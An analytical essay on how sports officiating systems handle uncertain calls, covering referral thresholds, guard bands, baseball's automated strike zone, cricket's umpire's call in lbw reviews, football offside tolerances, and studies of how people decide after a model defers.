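The rule may refer more cases than the officials can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes bounded abstention, in which the designer caps the share of cases the system may refer and, within that cap, minimises errors weighted by their seriousness. The paper's own method uses two caps on referral and requires neither these weights nor exact probabilities. It would suit a sport whose officials know how many incidents they can review but cannot agree on how serious a wrong penalty is.

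If the designer can wait until all the cases are in, a limited number of reviews is best used on those where e − h is largest. A live match doesn't allow this, because nobody knows in the tenth minute what will happen in the eightieth. The designer has to set the threshold from past matches and leave some spare review capacity. Suppose a VAR can review three incidents per match without unacceptable delay. If the threshold refers three on average, and incidents arise independently, about 35% of matches will produce more than three. To bring that down to one match in 20, the designer would have to set the threshold to refer only about 1.4 on average.

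### Guard bands

Inspectors who check a product against a legal limit face a similar problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to such checks, describes the simplest solution, called simple acceptance or shared risk. Both parties agree to treat the measured value as final, even though the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50% at the limit. They usually also require the measurement to be accurate enough for the purpose. Tennis follows this approach with live line calling, and the ITF's accuracy tests limit the uncertainty.

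The alternative is a guard band, which moves the point of decision away from the legal limit. In one of OIML's examples, police measure speed with a radar whose standard deviation is 2% of the reading. If they want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, they should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more. This protects drivers who kept to the limit, but many who were driving at 104 km/h escape a ticket. By requiring 99.9% certainty, the police treat a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as a missed one.

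Unlike an uncertain band, a guard band produces a ruling in every case. The driver measured at 104 km/h gets no ticket, and nobody reviews the reading. An inspector can also combine a guard band with a referral. The guide describes a laboratory that screens livestock for a banned steroid, with a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or more, when it is at least 95% sure that the sample exceeds the limit. A confirmation test then follows.

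### Baseball's choice to have no band

ABS calls a pitch a strike if any part of the ball touches any part of the zone, with no allowance for measurement error at the edge. The zone is flat and stands 8.5 inches behind the front edge of home plate. It is 17 inches wide, the same as the plate, and its height depends on the batter's (MLB, 2025). For a batter 5 feet 10 inches tall, it is about 18.6 inches high. The scoreboard graphic shows close misses to a tenth of an inch.

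Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) describes how the absence of a margin in ABS changed the way the site grades umpires. The site used to count a call as wrong only when the error was nearly certain. It dropped this tolerance after ABS arrived, because a call that a challenge can overturn is now wrong by definition. The site's analysis of past data suggests that this change alone raises the number of calls graded as wrong by about 1.5 per 100 pitches.

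MLB kept a tolerance when it last changed how it grades umpires. Umpires had two inches of leeway around the edge of the strike zone for two decades, until a new labour agreement cut it to three-quarters of an inch for 2025, according to CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires, leading to fewer called strikes* (2025). Under the old leeway, the league graded its best umpire at 98.5% and its worst at 96% (The Ringer, 2026).

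Some umpires consider the difference unfair. Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) relays a report in The Athletic that they feel ABS holds them to a "near-impossible standard". EssentiallySports reports that they complain ABS regularly overturns calls on pitches within a sixth of an inch of the edge. Michael Hill, an MLB executive, replied that umpires had been right on 47% of challenged pitches, which he described as the closest ones.

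The two standards are compatible because one is for grading umpires and the other is for correcting calls. The three-quarters of an inch of leeway in grading is nearly five times the standard deviation of ABS's tracking error, so it mostly allows for the limits of human eyesight. An umpire can do the job well and still miss a pitch by half an inch, and the league can correct that call without blaming the umpire. If the concern is that fans judge umpires by overturned calls, the league could publish grades that include the leeway rather than let wrong calls stand.

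The number of rulings within the margin of error is small but not trivial. ABC7 reported a dozen among the opening weekend's 175 challenges, 42 of which were decided by less than half an inch. If the share within the margin stayed the same over the season's 10,557 challenges, there were about 720 such rulings, of which roughly 220 were wrong. Because this estimate is based on only 12 cases, the true number within the margin could easily be from 400 to 1,200.

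Some of those rulings came at important moments. Sports Info Solutions' *Two One-Of-A-Kind ABS Moments* (2026) describes a challenge that kept a game tied because ABS ruled the pitch a strike by 0.12 inch. With a standard deviation of 0.16 inch in measurement error, that ruling had about a 77% chance of being right.

The most disputed early ruling was closer still. ABS Observatory's *Detroit Tigers at Minnesota Twins* dates the game to 9 April. As Twins Daily tells it, Minnesota's Royce Lewis had three balls and one strike against him when the umpire called a fourth ball, which entitled him to walk to first base. Detroit's catcher challenged, and ABS showed that a sliver of the ball had touched the zone. Lewis had to go back to bat, and he struck out on the next pitch. It was the closest strike that ABS had confirmed up to then, according to Codify Baseball. (Minnesota won anyway, 3–1.)

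ABS applied its rule correctly, but the pitch was measured so close to the edge that the chance it really touched the zone was only slightly better than even. The call may therefore have been wrong, although Twins Daily concluded that the system had, by definition, got it exactly right.

A league could let the umpire's call stand unless ABS's measurement implied, say, a 95% probability that the call was wrong. This would spare umpires some doubtful corrections, but it would nearly double the number of wrong calls on pitches within about 0.26 inch of the strike zone's edge, on either side. ABS is wrong on roughly 23 of every 100 of those pitches, and the umpire with a standard deviation of 0.9 inch would be wrong on about 42.

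Defector nevertheless calls always deferring to the machine "philosophically wrong", because many people would rather have a human make the mistakes. A sport is entitled to that preference, and the cost rule can include it by giving a machine's mistakes more weight than a human's. On a pitch 0.1 inch from the edge, ABS is wrong about 27% of the time and the umpire about 46%. A band that let the umpire's call stand there would make sense only if a machine's mistake was at least 1.7 times as bad as a human's.

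### Football's alert and its tolerance

According to press reports, the threshold for offside alerts to assistant referees was 10 cm at the 2026 World Cup and 50 cm before that. FIFA described the alerts as covering "clear" offsides and gave no figure.

Measurement error is too small to explain a threshold of 50 cm. With the ball sensor and an assumed error of 2 cm for each player, the standard deviation of the measured gap is 2.9 cm. A player measured 10 cm offside would then be onside only about once in 3,500 cases. FIFA may have wanted the threshold to protect against gross errors, such as tracking the wrong player.

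A wrong flag is also harder to correct than a missed offside, which favours caution. If the assistant raises the flag wrongly and play stops, no review can restore the attack, whereas if the system gives no alert for a real offside, the VAR can still cancel the goal. But waiting can expose players to injury. According to TNT Sports, Taiwo Awoniyi of Nottingham Forest hit a goalpost in May 2025 and needed an induced coma, after play continued past an offside because the guidelines told assistants to delay the flag. FIFA named a lower risk of injury as one of the benefits of direct alerts. Greater harm from waiting raises c, which narrows the band, so the cost rule supports the move from 50 cm to 10 cm. If offside positions were spread evenly over that half metre, four out of five that used to produce no alert would now produce one.

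Referral also differs between the two sports. An MLB umpire's original call is based on a much less accurate view of the pitch than the tracking system's. A VAR has the tracking data and replays, and can check that the software chose the right player and the right moment. The VAR is therefore good at catching gross errors, but not at reviewing a player measured 1 cm offside, because the VAR's ruling depends on the same measurement.

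The Premier League reportedly also has a tolerance. AnalyiSport, which trains football analysts, says the league gives attackers the benefit of the doubt up to 5 cm, and that other leagues with the technology have dropped such a margin. It attributes the figure to the league's officiating guidelines, but this second-hand report does not confirm it.

If the report is right, the tolerance is a guard band rather than an uncertain band, because an attacker measured 3 cm offside is ruled onside without further review. AnalyiSport also reports that the league's cameras run at up to 100 frames a second. With the same 2 cm error per player, a gap changing at 8 metres a second and an official who picks the nearest frame, the standard deviation of the measured margin would be about 3.7 cm. An attacker measured 5 cm offside would then have a 91% chance of really being offside. A 5 cm tolerance therefore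 makes sense if wrongly disallowing a goal is about 11 times as bad as wrongly allowing one.

### Why the argument moves to a new edge

According to AnalyiSport, the 5 cm tolerance is meant to avoid "toenail" decisions. But a goal would stand if the system measured the attacker 4.9 cm offside but be disallowed at 5.1 cm, and the system can't reliably tell these positions apart, any more than it can tell 1 mm onside from 1 mm offside.

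The same objection applies to a proposal the baseball analyst Ryan Spaeder made after the Lewis ruling, that at least half the ball should have to cross the zone. He argued that counting any contact makes the zone about 22.8 inches wide, which is the width of the plate plus a whole ball on each side. The pitcher Matt Strahm replied that baseball would then have to reconsider the foul line, where a ball that touches the line is fair. Spaeder's rule would make the zone smaller, but some pitches would then have 49% of the ball inside the zone and others 51%, and ABS's calls on those pitches would be as uncertain as its call on the pitch to Lewis.

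A guard band changes what people argue about. Without one, an attacker measured 1 mm offside has nearly an even chance of having been onside, so a disallowed goal may be a mistake. With a 5 cm tolerance, an attacker penalised at 5.1 cm was very probably offside, and the complaint is about narrowly missing a concession, which is easier for a league to answer.

An uncertain band has two edges, one on each side of the strike zone's boundary. If the band extends 0.24 inch each way, a pitch measured 0.23 inch from the boundary goes to the reviewer and one measured 0.25 inch away gets a machine ruling. If pitches are spread evenly, twice as many land within a tenth of an inch of an edge as would land that close to a single boundary, but the side they land on matters less. A tiny measurement error at the original boundary can turn a right call into a wrong one, while the same error at the edge of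 a well-chosen band only changes whether the call is made by a machine with a 7% chance of error or a slower reviewer with a 5% chance.

A model's confidence in its judgment of a tackle can also vary between runs. If the threshold is 80%, the model might give 81% on one run and 79% on the next, so the same tackle would get a ruling the first time and a referral the second. The designer should fix the prompt's wording, the settings and the number of runs before the competition starts, so that an operator can't change the outcome by running the model again.

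## Deciding what stands when the system abstains

When a case falls inside the uncertain band, officials still have to decide the point or wicket. A sport can let the on-field decision stand, give one side the benefit of the doubt, repeat the play, or have a second official make a new decision.

Letting the on-field decision stand makes most sense when the official saw something that the system did not. It benefits the side the official ruled for, and it leaves uncorrected all the official's mistakes in cases where the system abstains, including any caused by bias.

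Giving one side the benefit of the doubt produces the same result whoever is officiating, but every mistake then hurts the same side. If 40% of the undecided balls in cricket really crossed the boundary and officials always rule that they did not, 40% of those rulings are wrong, all of them against the batting team. Players can also exploit the rule. An attacker who knows that close offside calls go his way can risk standing a few centimetres further forward.

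Repeating the play is a compromise that gives both sides a chance of winning the point, whoever really won it. If a tennis server wins 65% of points, for example, a replay gives the server a 65% chance and the receiver a 35% chance. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a replay gives the wrong player half a point on average, the same as tossing a coin. When the evidence makes it 80% likely that the server won, awarding the server the point gives the wrong player 0.2 of a point on average, while replaying gives them 0.41. A replay therefore suits cases with almost no evidence, such as the point that Wimbledon replayed in 2025 after its line-calling system failed. It also needs a standard starting position, such as a serve, so it would not work for a disputed goal, where the attack that led to it cannot be restaged.

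Having a second official decide afresh works only if that official has better evidence, because they remove the first official's mistakes but add their own. Cricket does this for run-outs, in which a fielder breaks the wicket before a running batter reaches safety. An umpire who is unsure can pass the decision to the third umpire, who watches replays off the field. For leg before wicket, where the evidence includes a prediction, cricket lets the on-field decision stand when the system abstains.

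### How a leg-before-wicket review works

A cricket bowler tries to hit the wicket, which is three stumps with two small pieces of wood, the bails, resting on top. The leg before wicket (lbw) rule stops batters from defending the wicket with their padded legs instead of the bat. A batter can be out lbw only if the ball would have hit the wicket and did not touch the bat before it hit the batter's body.

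The ball must also not have bounced outside the line of the leg stump, the outer stump on the side where the batter's legs are, and it must have hit the batter in line with the stumps. If the batter made no genuine attempt to play the ball, a hit outside the off stump, the outer stump on the opposite side, also counts.

The fielding side appeals, and the umpire at the bowler's end answers "out" or "not out". The batter can then ask for a review of an "out", or the fielding captain of a "not out", within 15 seconds. The ECB's *Decision Review System*, the 2026 protocol of the England and Wales Cricket Board, sets out what follows. The third umpire checks that the delivery was legal and that the ball did not touch the bat. The tracking system then reports on three things:

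- Pitching is where the ball bounced, relative to the strip of ground between the two sets of stumps. The result depends on the centre of the ball and can be "in line", "outside off" or "outside leg". There is no umpire's call.
- Impact is where the ball hit the batter. The result is "in line" if the ball's centre was between the lines of the outer stumps, "umpire's call" if only part of the ball was and the centre was not, and "outside" if no part of it was.
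- Wicket is where the ball would have gone next. The result is "hitting" if the centre of the ball would have passed inside the outline of the stumps and bails, "umpire's call" if the ball would have touched the wicket with its centre outside that outline, and "missing" if it would not have touched at all.

For a batter who tried to play the ball, a "not out" becomes "out" only if the ball did not pitch outside leg stump, the impact was in line and the ball was hitting the stumps. An "out" becomes "not out" if the ball pitched outside leg stump, the impact was outside or the ball was missing the stumps. If the only doubt is an umpire's call on impact or wicket, the on-field decision stands.

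The system can also abstain on part of the question. If the ball hits the batter before bouncing, but would have bounced before reaching the stumps, the system cannot predict its height because the cameras have no bounce to track. The third umpire then advises only on the ball's sideways line, and the on-field umpire judges its height.

### One ball, two results

A cricket ball has a radius of about 36 mm. Suppose one pitches in line and hits the pad in line, and the system predicts that its centre would have passed 10 mm outside the outer edge of leg stump. About 26 mm of the ball would have overlapped the stump, so the result is umpire's call.

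If the umpire says "out" and the batter asks for a review, the batter is still out. If the umpire says "not out" to the same ball and the fielding captain asks for a review, the batter stays in. The table compares this ball with three others. The last two columns give the chance that each ball would have hit the wicket, assuming that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mm or 20 mm. These are Hawkins's accuracy figures for ordinary balls (5 mm) and for balls that hit the pad very soon after bouncing (20 mm), treated here as standard deviations.

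| Predicted path | Result for wicket | After review of "out" | After review of "not out" | Chance of a hit, 5 mm | Chance of a hit, 20 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps by 40 mm | Hitting | Out | Out | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Overlaps by 26 mm | Umpire's call | Out | Not out | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Overlaps by 5 mm | Umpire's call | Out | Not out | 84% | 60% |
| Misses by 5 mm | Missing | Not out | Not out | 16% | 40% |

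Cricket's band lies entirely on the hitting side of the point where the ball just touches the wicket. Under the laws, any contact is enough, so a band meant only to allow for tracking error would extend on both sides of that point. A "not out" stands until the predicted overlap reaches 36 mm, but the third umpire must overturn an "out" if the system predicts a miss of 1 mm. Even with the smaller error, such a ball would have hit the wicket 42% of the time.

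In *Television killed the umpiring star*, a 2016 essay defending umpire's call, Kartikeya Date argues that the rule is meant to overturn only decisions that can be refuted. That is a fair description of how the rule treats a "not out", but not an "out". Date's own example is Sachin Tendulkar's reprieve in the 2011 World Cup semi-final, when the umpire Ian Gould gave him out and the tracker showed the ball barely missing leg stump. Date considers Gould's decision perfectly reasonable, but a review under the 2026 protocol would still overturn it.

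### When the prediction has too far to go

Under the ECB's rules, an on-field "not out" stands if the ball hit the batter 300 cm or more from the stumps, even if the tracker predicts that it would have hit middle stump. The same applies between 250 and 300 cm if the ball had travelled less than 40 cm since bouncing.

*Umpire's Call explained* (2022), from Cricket Australia's website, gives two examples. A ball from Maheesh Theekshana hit Aaron Finch's pad 290 cm from the stumps, so another 10 cm would have made it an umpire's call. James Anderson survived a review because the ball had bounced just in front of his pad, which left too little flight to project its path. Date reports that Hawkins said in 2011 that there is either enough data for a reliable prediction or there isn't, and Hawk-Eye classes any lbw with less than 40 cm between bounce and pad as "extreme".

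These limits apply only to reviews of "not out" decisions. If the umpire gives out a batter who was struck 320 cm from the stumps, and the tracker predicts that the ball would have missed, the decision changes to not out, though that prediction is no more reliable than a prediction that the ball would have hit. This difference favours the batter, and the ECB gives no reason for it.

The distances are also a crude measure of uncertainty. In a simplified system, the ball's path could be predicted by extending a straight line through two tracked positions. If the cameras follow the ball for 2 metres after the bounce and it hits the pad 3 metres from the stumps, the predicted position has about 3 times the error of a single measurement. If they follow it for only 20 cm and it hits the pad 2 metres from the stumps, the prediction has about 15 times that error. Yet the limits allow only the second,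 less accurate prediction to overturn a "not out". The difference in error is smaller in real systems, but a limit based on the estimated error of each prediction would be more consistent. It would have to be simple enough for an umpire to apply, which may be why cricket uses distances.

### Why the band is half a ball wide

Tracking error explains only part of the band's width. The Hindu's *What changes has the ICC made to the way LBW decisions are* (2021) cites a 2016 review by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which put the error in the predicted position at up to 8 mm sideways and 23 mm in height. The review assumed at least four uninterrupted frames between the bounce and the pad. Half a ball is more than four times the sideways error and about one and a half times the height error.

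A band designed only to allow for measurement error would therefore be narrower at the sides of the wicket than at the top. With a standard deviation of 5 mm, a margin of 12 mm on each side of the point of contact would make at least 99% of overturned decisions right. With a standard deviation of 20 mm, the margin would have to be 47 mm, wider than the present band. The present margin of half a ball lets the umpire's decision stand too often on most deliveries and is slightly too small on the hardest ones.

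The rest of the width protects the umpire's role, as the International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's world governing body, openly acknowledges. Anil Kumble, who then chaired the ICC's cricket committee, explains in *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS* (Muthu, 2021) that the review system exists to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire "as the decision maker on the field of play". He also says the element of prediction should be kept in mind, but he doesn't present it as the only reason.

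Protecting that role means that some errors the tracker could have corrected will stand. Suppose an umpire's judgement of the ball's path has a standard deviation of 5 cm (an invented figure). The umpire would give "not out" for about 30% of balls that were going to hit the leg stump by 26 mm, and no review could overturn those decisions.

### How the band has changed

The ICC has twice made it easier to overturn a "not out". Before October 2016, a "not out" could be overturned only if the centre of the ball was inside a zone that ran from the middle of the off stump to the middle of the leg stump, and up to the bottom of the bails. A ball could be an umpire's call even if its centre would have hit the outer half of the leg stump. The ICC then moved the sides of the zone to the outer edges of those stumps (*'Umpire's Call' overhaul for DRS*, 2016). A stump is about 36 mm thick, so each side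 moved out by about 18 mm, and the umpire's-call band there shrank from about 54 mm to 36 mm.

In April 2021 the ICC raised the top of the zone from the bottom of the bails to the top of the bails. Mitchell Starc survived a review in December 2020 because the ball would only have clipped the bails. *Umpire's Call explained* notes that he would have been out under the new rule. The change narrowed the band at the top of the wicket, where the tracker is least accurate, but the band is still half a ball wide, which is more than the 23 mm error.

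If an umpire gives a batter out caught but the review shows that the ball hit the pad and never touched the bat, the third umpire checks for lbw. Until a change in 2025, the batter was not out if that check produced an umpire's call. Wisden's *ICC playing conditions* reports that the batter is now out, because the umpire's original decision was "out".

This is a strange use of the on-field decision. An umpire who thought the ball had come off the bat had no reason to consider whether it would have hit the stumps, so the "out" was not a judgement about lbw. In practice the ICC has moved the benefit of the doubt from the batter to the bowler. That may be reasonable, but deference to the umpire's judgement doesn't justify it.

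The band seems unchanged since 2021. The ICC's *Playing Conditions* for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup use the same zones and distances as the ECB. The Express Tribune's *ICC introduces new playing conditions with time-wasting penalties* (2026) lists the main changes that took effect on 1 October 2026, and none of them concerns umpire's call.

### The players' objection

Many players dislike a rule under which the same ball can be out or not out. As India's captain, Virat Kohli complained that umpire's call caused a lot of confusion, and that by "basic cricket common sense" it should not matter how much of the ball was hitting the stumps. Tendulkar and Shane Warne had taken the same view. Kumar Sangakkara, the former Sri Lanka captain, wanted any ball that the tracker predicts will hit the stumps to be out on review, whatever the umpire decided.

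The ICC replies with Kumble's defence of the umpire's role. Date adds that the third umpire is reviewing the answer already given to the appeal. If the tracker's estimate decided every review, he asks, why have an umpire give a decision? He says the band allows for things the estimate leaves out, such as differences between stadiums and in video quality, much as engineers build extra strength into a concrete beam to cover what their calculations omit.

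The comparison would be more convincing if the margin also applied to an "out". An engineer adds strength because a beam that is too weak does much more harm than one that is too strong. Justifying a one-sided margin requires showing that wrongly giving a batter out is that much worse than wrongly letting one stay in, and Date does not argue this.

Date's question about the umpire's purpose is also weaker than it looks, because without umpire's call, umpires would still decide every appeal that nobody reviewed. In the ICC figures Date gives for 2013 to 2016, that was about three out of four lbw appeals. Baseball umpires do the same job without a band like umpire's call.

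The players are right about the middle of the band. When the tracker predicts that an ordinary ball would overlap the stump by 26 mm, the ball would almost certainly have hit, and two batters who face it can get different results only because the umpires answered differently. The players' case is weaker when the predicted overlap is close to zero. At 1 mm, the tracker is little better than chance, yet Sangakkara's rule would use its prediction to overturn an umpire's "not out". A band of 10 or 15 mm would remove most of the cases that players complain about and keep those too close for the tracker to decide reliably. It would also overturn more umpires' decisions, which the ICC may not accept.

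Part of the trouble is that the picture doesn't show the system's uncertainty. According to Date, Hawk-Eye once suggested drawing an ellipse around the predicted ball to show it, but broadcasters preferred a definitive image. Viewers therefore see a solid ball hitting a stump and then learn that the batter is not out.

The rule also makes results depend on umpires' habits. The cricket writer Scyld Berry, quoted in The Hindu, thought that umpires had started giving more batters out on marginal appeals after seeing how many balls would have hit the stumps. Such a shift can affect results without any rule change, because either decision stands within the band. Bias can affect results in the same way. When the ICC allowed home umpires during the pandemic, it gave each team an extra review per innings to account for unconscious bias. An extra review can correct a biased decision in a clear case,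 but not one within the band.

### Who pays for an undecided review

The ECB protocol normally allows a team one unsuccessful review per innings. At the 2026 men's T20 World Cup, the limit was two. A review that fails solely because of an umpire's call on an lbw does not count towards the limit.

The protocol gives no reason for this. Players probably keep the review because the decision was close enough for a sensible player to question, and the limit exists to discourage hopeless reviews. A fielding captain may also keep it because the tracker has the ball hitting the stumps, so the captain was right about the ball and the review failed only because the umpire's decision stands under the rules. That reason doesn't apply to a batter who challenges an "out", because a tracker estimate that the ball was clipping the stumps supports the umpire.

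The exemption makes marginal reviews much less risky. In Date's ICC figures, about one in five lbw reviews succeed. Assuming another 30% end as umpire's calls, a team would lose its review 50% of the time instead of 80%. A team allowed one unsuccessful review could then make two lbw reviews on average before running out, instead of 1.25. The drawback is more interruptions, many of which don't change the decision.

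Other undecided reviews get harsher treatment. If a batter is sure that the ball touched the bat but the replays and sound are inconclusive, the on-field decision stands and the team loses its review. The match referee can restore a review if a technical failure prevented a proper conclusion, but not if the equipment worked and the evidence was unclear. The only apparent reason why a team should lose a review for unclear evidence, but not for a ball that clips the stumps, is that an umpire's call is easy to identify, while "inconclusive" covers a wider range of cases, including some with no real evidence for the challenge.

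Pitching has no umpire's call, so a team can also lose a review by a few millimetres. In an Ashes Test in Hobart, Australia's Alex Carey overturned an "out" decision because just over half the ball had pitched outside leg stump. *Umpire's Call explained* points out that England would have lost a review if the umpire had said "not out" and they had challenged it.

The article suggests that pitching has no band because the cameras see the bounce, so no prediction is needed. This explains the band on the wicket test better than the one on the impact test. The impact test has a band of half a ball, even though the ball hits the pad and locating the impact needs little or no prediction. The ICC declined to explain the difference.

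### Boundaries and catches

The same protocol handles boundaries differently. A ball that reaches the edge of the field scores four runs, or six if it gets there without bouncing. When a fielder dives to stop the ball, the umpire can ask the third umpire whether the fielder was touching the boundary and the ball at the same time. If the replays are inconclusive, the ECB and the ICC both presume that no boundary was scored.

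An umpire in the middle of the field has a poor view of a fielder's heel at the edge, so there is often no on-field decision worth preserving. A fixed presumption that the fielder didn't touch the boundary is easy to apply, and both teams bat, so each may benefit from it. Its mistakes all go against the batting side, but they usually lose that side only a few runs. The stakes are higher for a catch near the edge, because a catch doesn't count if the fielder is touching the boundary. On the face of it, the batter would then be out under the presumption.

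The ECB and the ICC have chosen different defaults for disputed catches, such as those where the ball may have touched the ground first. The ECB requires an umpire who asks for help to first give a "soft signal" of out or not out, which stands if the third umpire finds the replays inconclusive. The ICC had no soft signal at the 2026 men's T20 World Cup, so the third umpire decided afresh.

The umpire gives the soft signal after talking to the other umpire and failing to reach a decision, so it may be little more than a guess. It can still be useful if the umpire had a partial view, because an opinion held with 60% confidence is better than none when the replays show nothing. The ICC's approach avoids giving weight to a guess, but its conditions for these referrals state no default for unclear replays, so the third umpire still has to choose.

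### Overlapping lines in Dutch football

In the 2020/21 season, the Eredivisie, the top Dutch football division, judged offside by a rule much like umpire's call. The VAR drew a line 5 cm wide for the attacker and another for the defender. If the lines touched or overlapped, the VAR did not intervene, and the on-field decision stood. Assuming each line was centred on the relevant part of the body, the lines touched whenever the measured gap was 5 cm or less in either direction, so the on-field decision stood within a band 10 cm wide.

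Unlike cricket's band, this one protects both decisions equally. An attacker measured 3 cm offside or 3 cm onside stayed offside if the assistant had flagged and onside if not.

The Premier League interpreted the same picture differently. According to its *How offsides are determined by VAR*, from 2021/22 a marginal offside counted as onside if the thicker lines shown to viewers overlapped. An attacker 3 cm offside was therefore given onside even if the assistant had flagged correctly. This guard band favours the attacker and gives two attackers in the same position the same result.

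The English rule seems better for offside because the assistant's opinion adds so little. When the gap between an attacker and a defender changes at 8 metres a second, it changes by 5 cm in about 6 milliseconds. No assistant can judge the moment of a pass that finely while also watching the defensive line. Within the Dutch band, the on-field decision was probably close to chance, and keeping it mainly avoided overruling an official without good evidence. The English rule's drawback is that every mistake within its tolerance helps the attack.

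Neither rule would have affected many matches. *De VAR in cijfers*, from the Dutch football association (KNVB), counts 119 uses of the virtual offside lines in 306 Eredivisie matches in 2020/21, and the lines can have overlapped in only some of those. The association also assessed all 98 VAR interventions that season. It judged that the advice led to the right decision in 85 and the wrong one in 10. In the other three, the right decision remained in doubt even after the advice.

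## Handing the case to a human official

Referral improves calls only if the right cases reach the official and the official decides them better than the machine would have. That depends on who asks for the review, what the official sees, how much time there is, and how sure the official must be before changing the call.

### Who asks for the review

In English cricket, a decision can reach the third umpire in three ways during the same match. Where the equipment allows, the third umpire checks the bowler's feet on every delivery without being asked. The on-field umpire can refer run-outs, doubtful catches and boundaries. Players can challenge almost any decision about whether a batter is out, including one that the umpire chose not to refer.

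Each trigger for referral misses some mistakes. An umpire who is confidently wrong sees no reason to refer, and players challenge only what they notice. A system that refers every case below its confidence threshold won't refer those it got wrong with high confidence. Using more than one trigger therefore makes sense, provided that the extra reviews don't delay play too much.

Under the ECB protocol, the evidence available to the third umpire also depends on who asks for the review. If a player asks, the third umpire can use replays, the stump microphones, ball tracking and a sound-based system that detects whether the ball touched the bat. If the on-field umpire asks, the third umpire can use only replays, even if the broadcaster is running the other technology. The protocol includes no reason for this difference, and it is hard to see why the quality of a review should depend on who requested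 it.

Players have 15 seconds to request a review, and the umpire prompts them after ten. The ground's big screen must not show a replay until the time is up, and the dressing room must not send signals. These rules stop a team from basing its request on what someone has seen on television.

The protocol sets no such limit on the review itself. A short limit would be reasonable if the reviewer's job is to correct clear errors, since an error that takes four minutes to find is probably not clear. A reviewer who has to decide the case from scratch needs longer.

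### Correcting clear errors or deciding afresh

Football's VARs apply the first of these standards. According to the Premier League's *What VAR cannot do / Threshold for intervention* (2024), the referee's call stands unless the VAR considers it a "clear and obvious error" on the evidence readily available. Subjective decisions need clear evidence and must take into account "what football expects". Technology supplies the evidence for factual decisions. The on-field referee makes the final decision, so a VAR who finds a clear error still has to persuade the referee.

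Umpire's call in cricket also protects the original decision, but it relies on a measured distance. Whether an error is "clear and obvious" is a matter of opinion, and two VARs watching the same tackle may disagree. The league seems to accept this, as it lists ending debates about subjective calls among the things VAR cannot do.

Some deference to the referee is sound even if nobody cares about the referee's authority, because the referee's call is evidence too. Suppose that half of all disputed penalty incidents are fouls and that referees call 75% of these incidents correctly. From the replays alone, the VAR thinks there is a 70% chance that the referee was wrong. If the referee's view and the replays are independent evidence, the odds that the call was right are

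(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.30 / 0.70) = 1.29

The probability that the call was correct is therefore 56%, so it should stand, although the VAR would have ruled the other way. If the replays made the VAR 80% sure of a mistake, the probability would drop to 43% and the call should change. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the VAR should intervene once their confidence from the replays that the call was wrong exceeds the referee's success rate on such incidents.

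A stricter standard than that lets some calls stand even though they are probably wrong. If VARs intervene only when they are 90% sure, a call that looks 85% likely to be wrong on the replays will stand, and about 65% of such calls will be mistakes. A league may accept these mistakes to keep the game moving, but it should do so knowingly. The calculation also suggests that the standard should depend on how well the referee saw the incident. A referee whose view was blocked is right only about half the time, so the VAR should decide that incident afresh. The league's published threshold doesn't take the referee's view into account.

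The reviewer can weigh the two pieces of evidence properly only if the opinion from the replays is independent. In English cricket, the on-field umpire tells the third umpire the original decision before the review begins, which may influence what the third umpire sees. The reviewer could instead report what the replays show before hearing the decision, and then apply the standard. This would work better for a reviewer in a central office than for one who has just watched the incident live.

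### What the third umpire may say

Under the ECB protocol, a third umpire who cannot decide "with a high degree of confidence" whether to change the on-field decision must answer "inconclusive", and the decision stands. The third umpire "must not give answers conveying likelihoods or probabilities".

The protocol doesn't explain the ban, but there are good reasons for it. Nobody has published figures on whether third umpires are right 80% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and an unchecked number could mislead the umpire who hears it. Different umpires might also act on the same number differently, with one changing the decision at 60% and another at 80%. A fixed set of answers avoids this, keeps the exchange short, and spares batters from hearing that they are out because of a 60% chance.

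The drawback is that "inconclusive" covers very different cases. Suppose an umpire gives a batter out caught but is only 55% sure that the ball touched the bat. After watching the replays, the third umpire is 85% sure that it didn't, which falls short of a high degree of confidence. If the two opinions are independent, and edges and misses are equally common in such cases, the chance that the ball touched the bat is about 18%, but the batter is still out. If the replays had shown nothing either way, the chance would have been 55%, and the third umpire would still have answered "inconclusive".

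The protocol tries to have the third umpire report the evidence without estimating probabilities. The third umpire must not withhold any factual information that might help, and the on-field umpire is supposed to decide using those facts together with "their recollection and opinion of the original incident". This is hard to reconcile with the rule that the original decision stands whenever the third umpire says the replay is "inconclusive", because an umpire who was barely sure of the decision ought to change it on weaker evidence than one who was certain.

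On balance, the ban is defensible during a match while nobody has tested how well third umpires judge their own certainty. It would be better for them to record a probability privately after each review. The board could then compare those numbers with later rulings by a panel and decide what "a high degree of confidence" should mean. The third umpire could also say whether the cameras had no usable view or a good view of something too close to call, without revealing a probability.

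The argument for the ban is weaker when the probability comes from a machine whose calibration the sport has tested. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a randomised trial, compared software that showed its uncertainty with software that gave only its advice. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty decided faster and were better protected against bad advice to approve the wrong medication. The trial had only 15 people in each group, which is too few to settle much, but its results do not support the concern that probabilities slow people down.

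### How people decide after a machine abstains

Setting a threshold requires estimating the human's error rate on referred cases. Designers often base that estimate on people working alone, but several experiments suggest that people behave differently when they know a machine has declined to rule.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. A model judged whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred those on which it was less reliable than people. Then 198 volunteers judged 80 of the deferred photographs, 20 under each of four conditions. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. They were right about 56% of the time when shown only the model's prediction, and about 59% when given both pieces of information.

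The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder when they learned that the model had deferred. That gain may not carry over to sport. The volunteers didn't know that the model had deferred on all 80 photographs, so they learned something new from the message, whereas an official who receives only referred cases already knows they are difficult.

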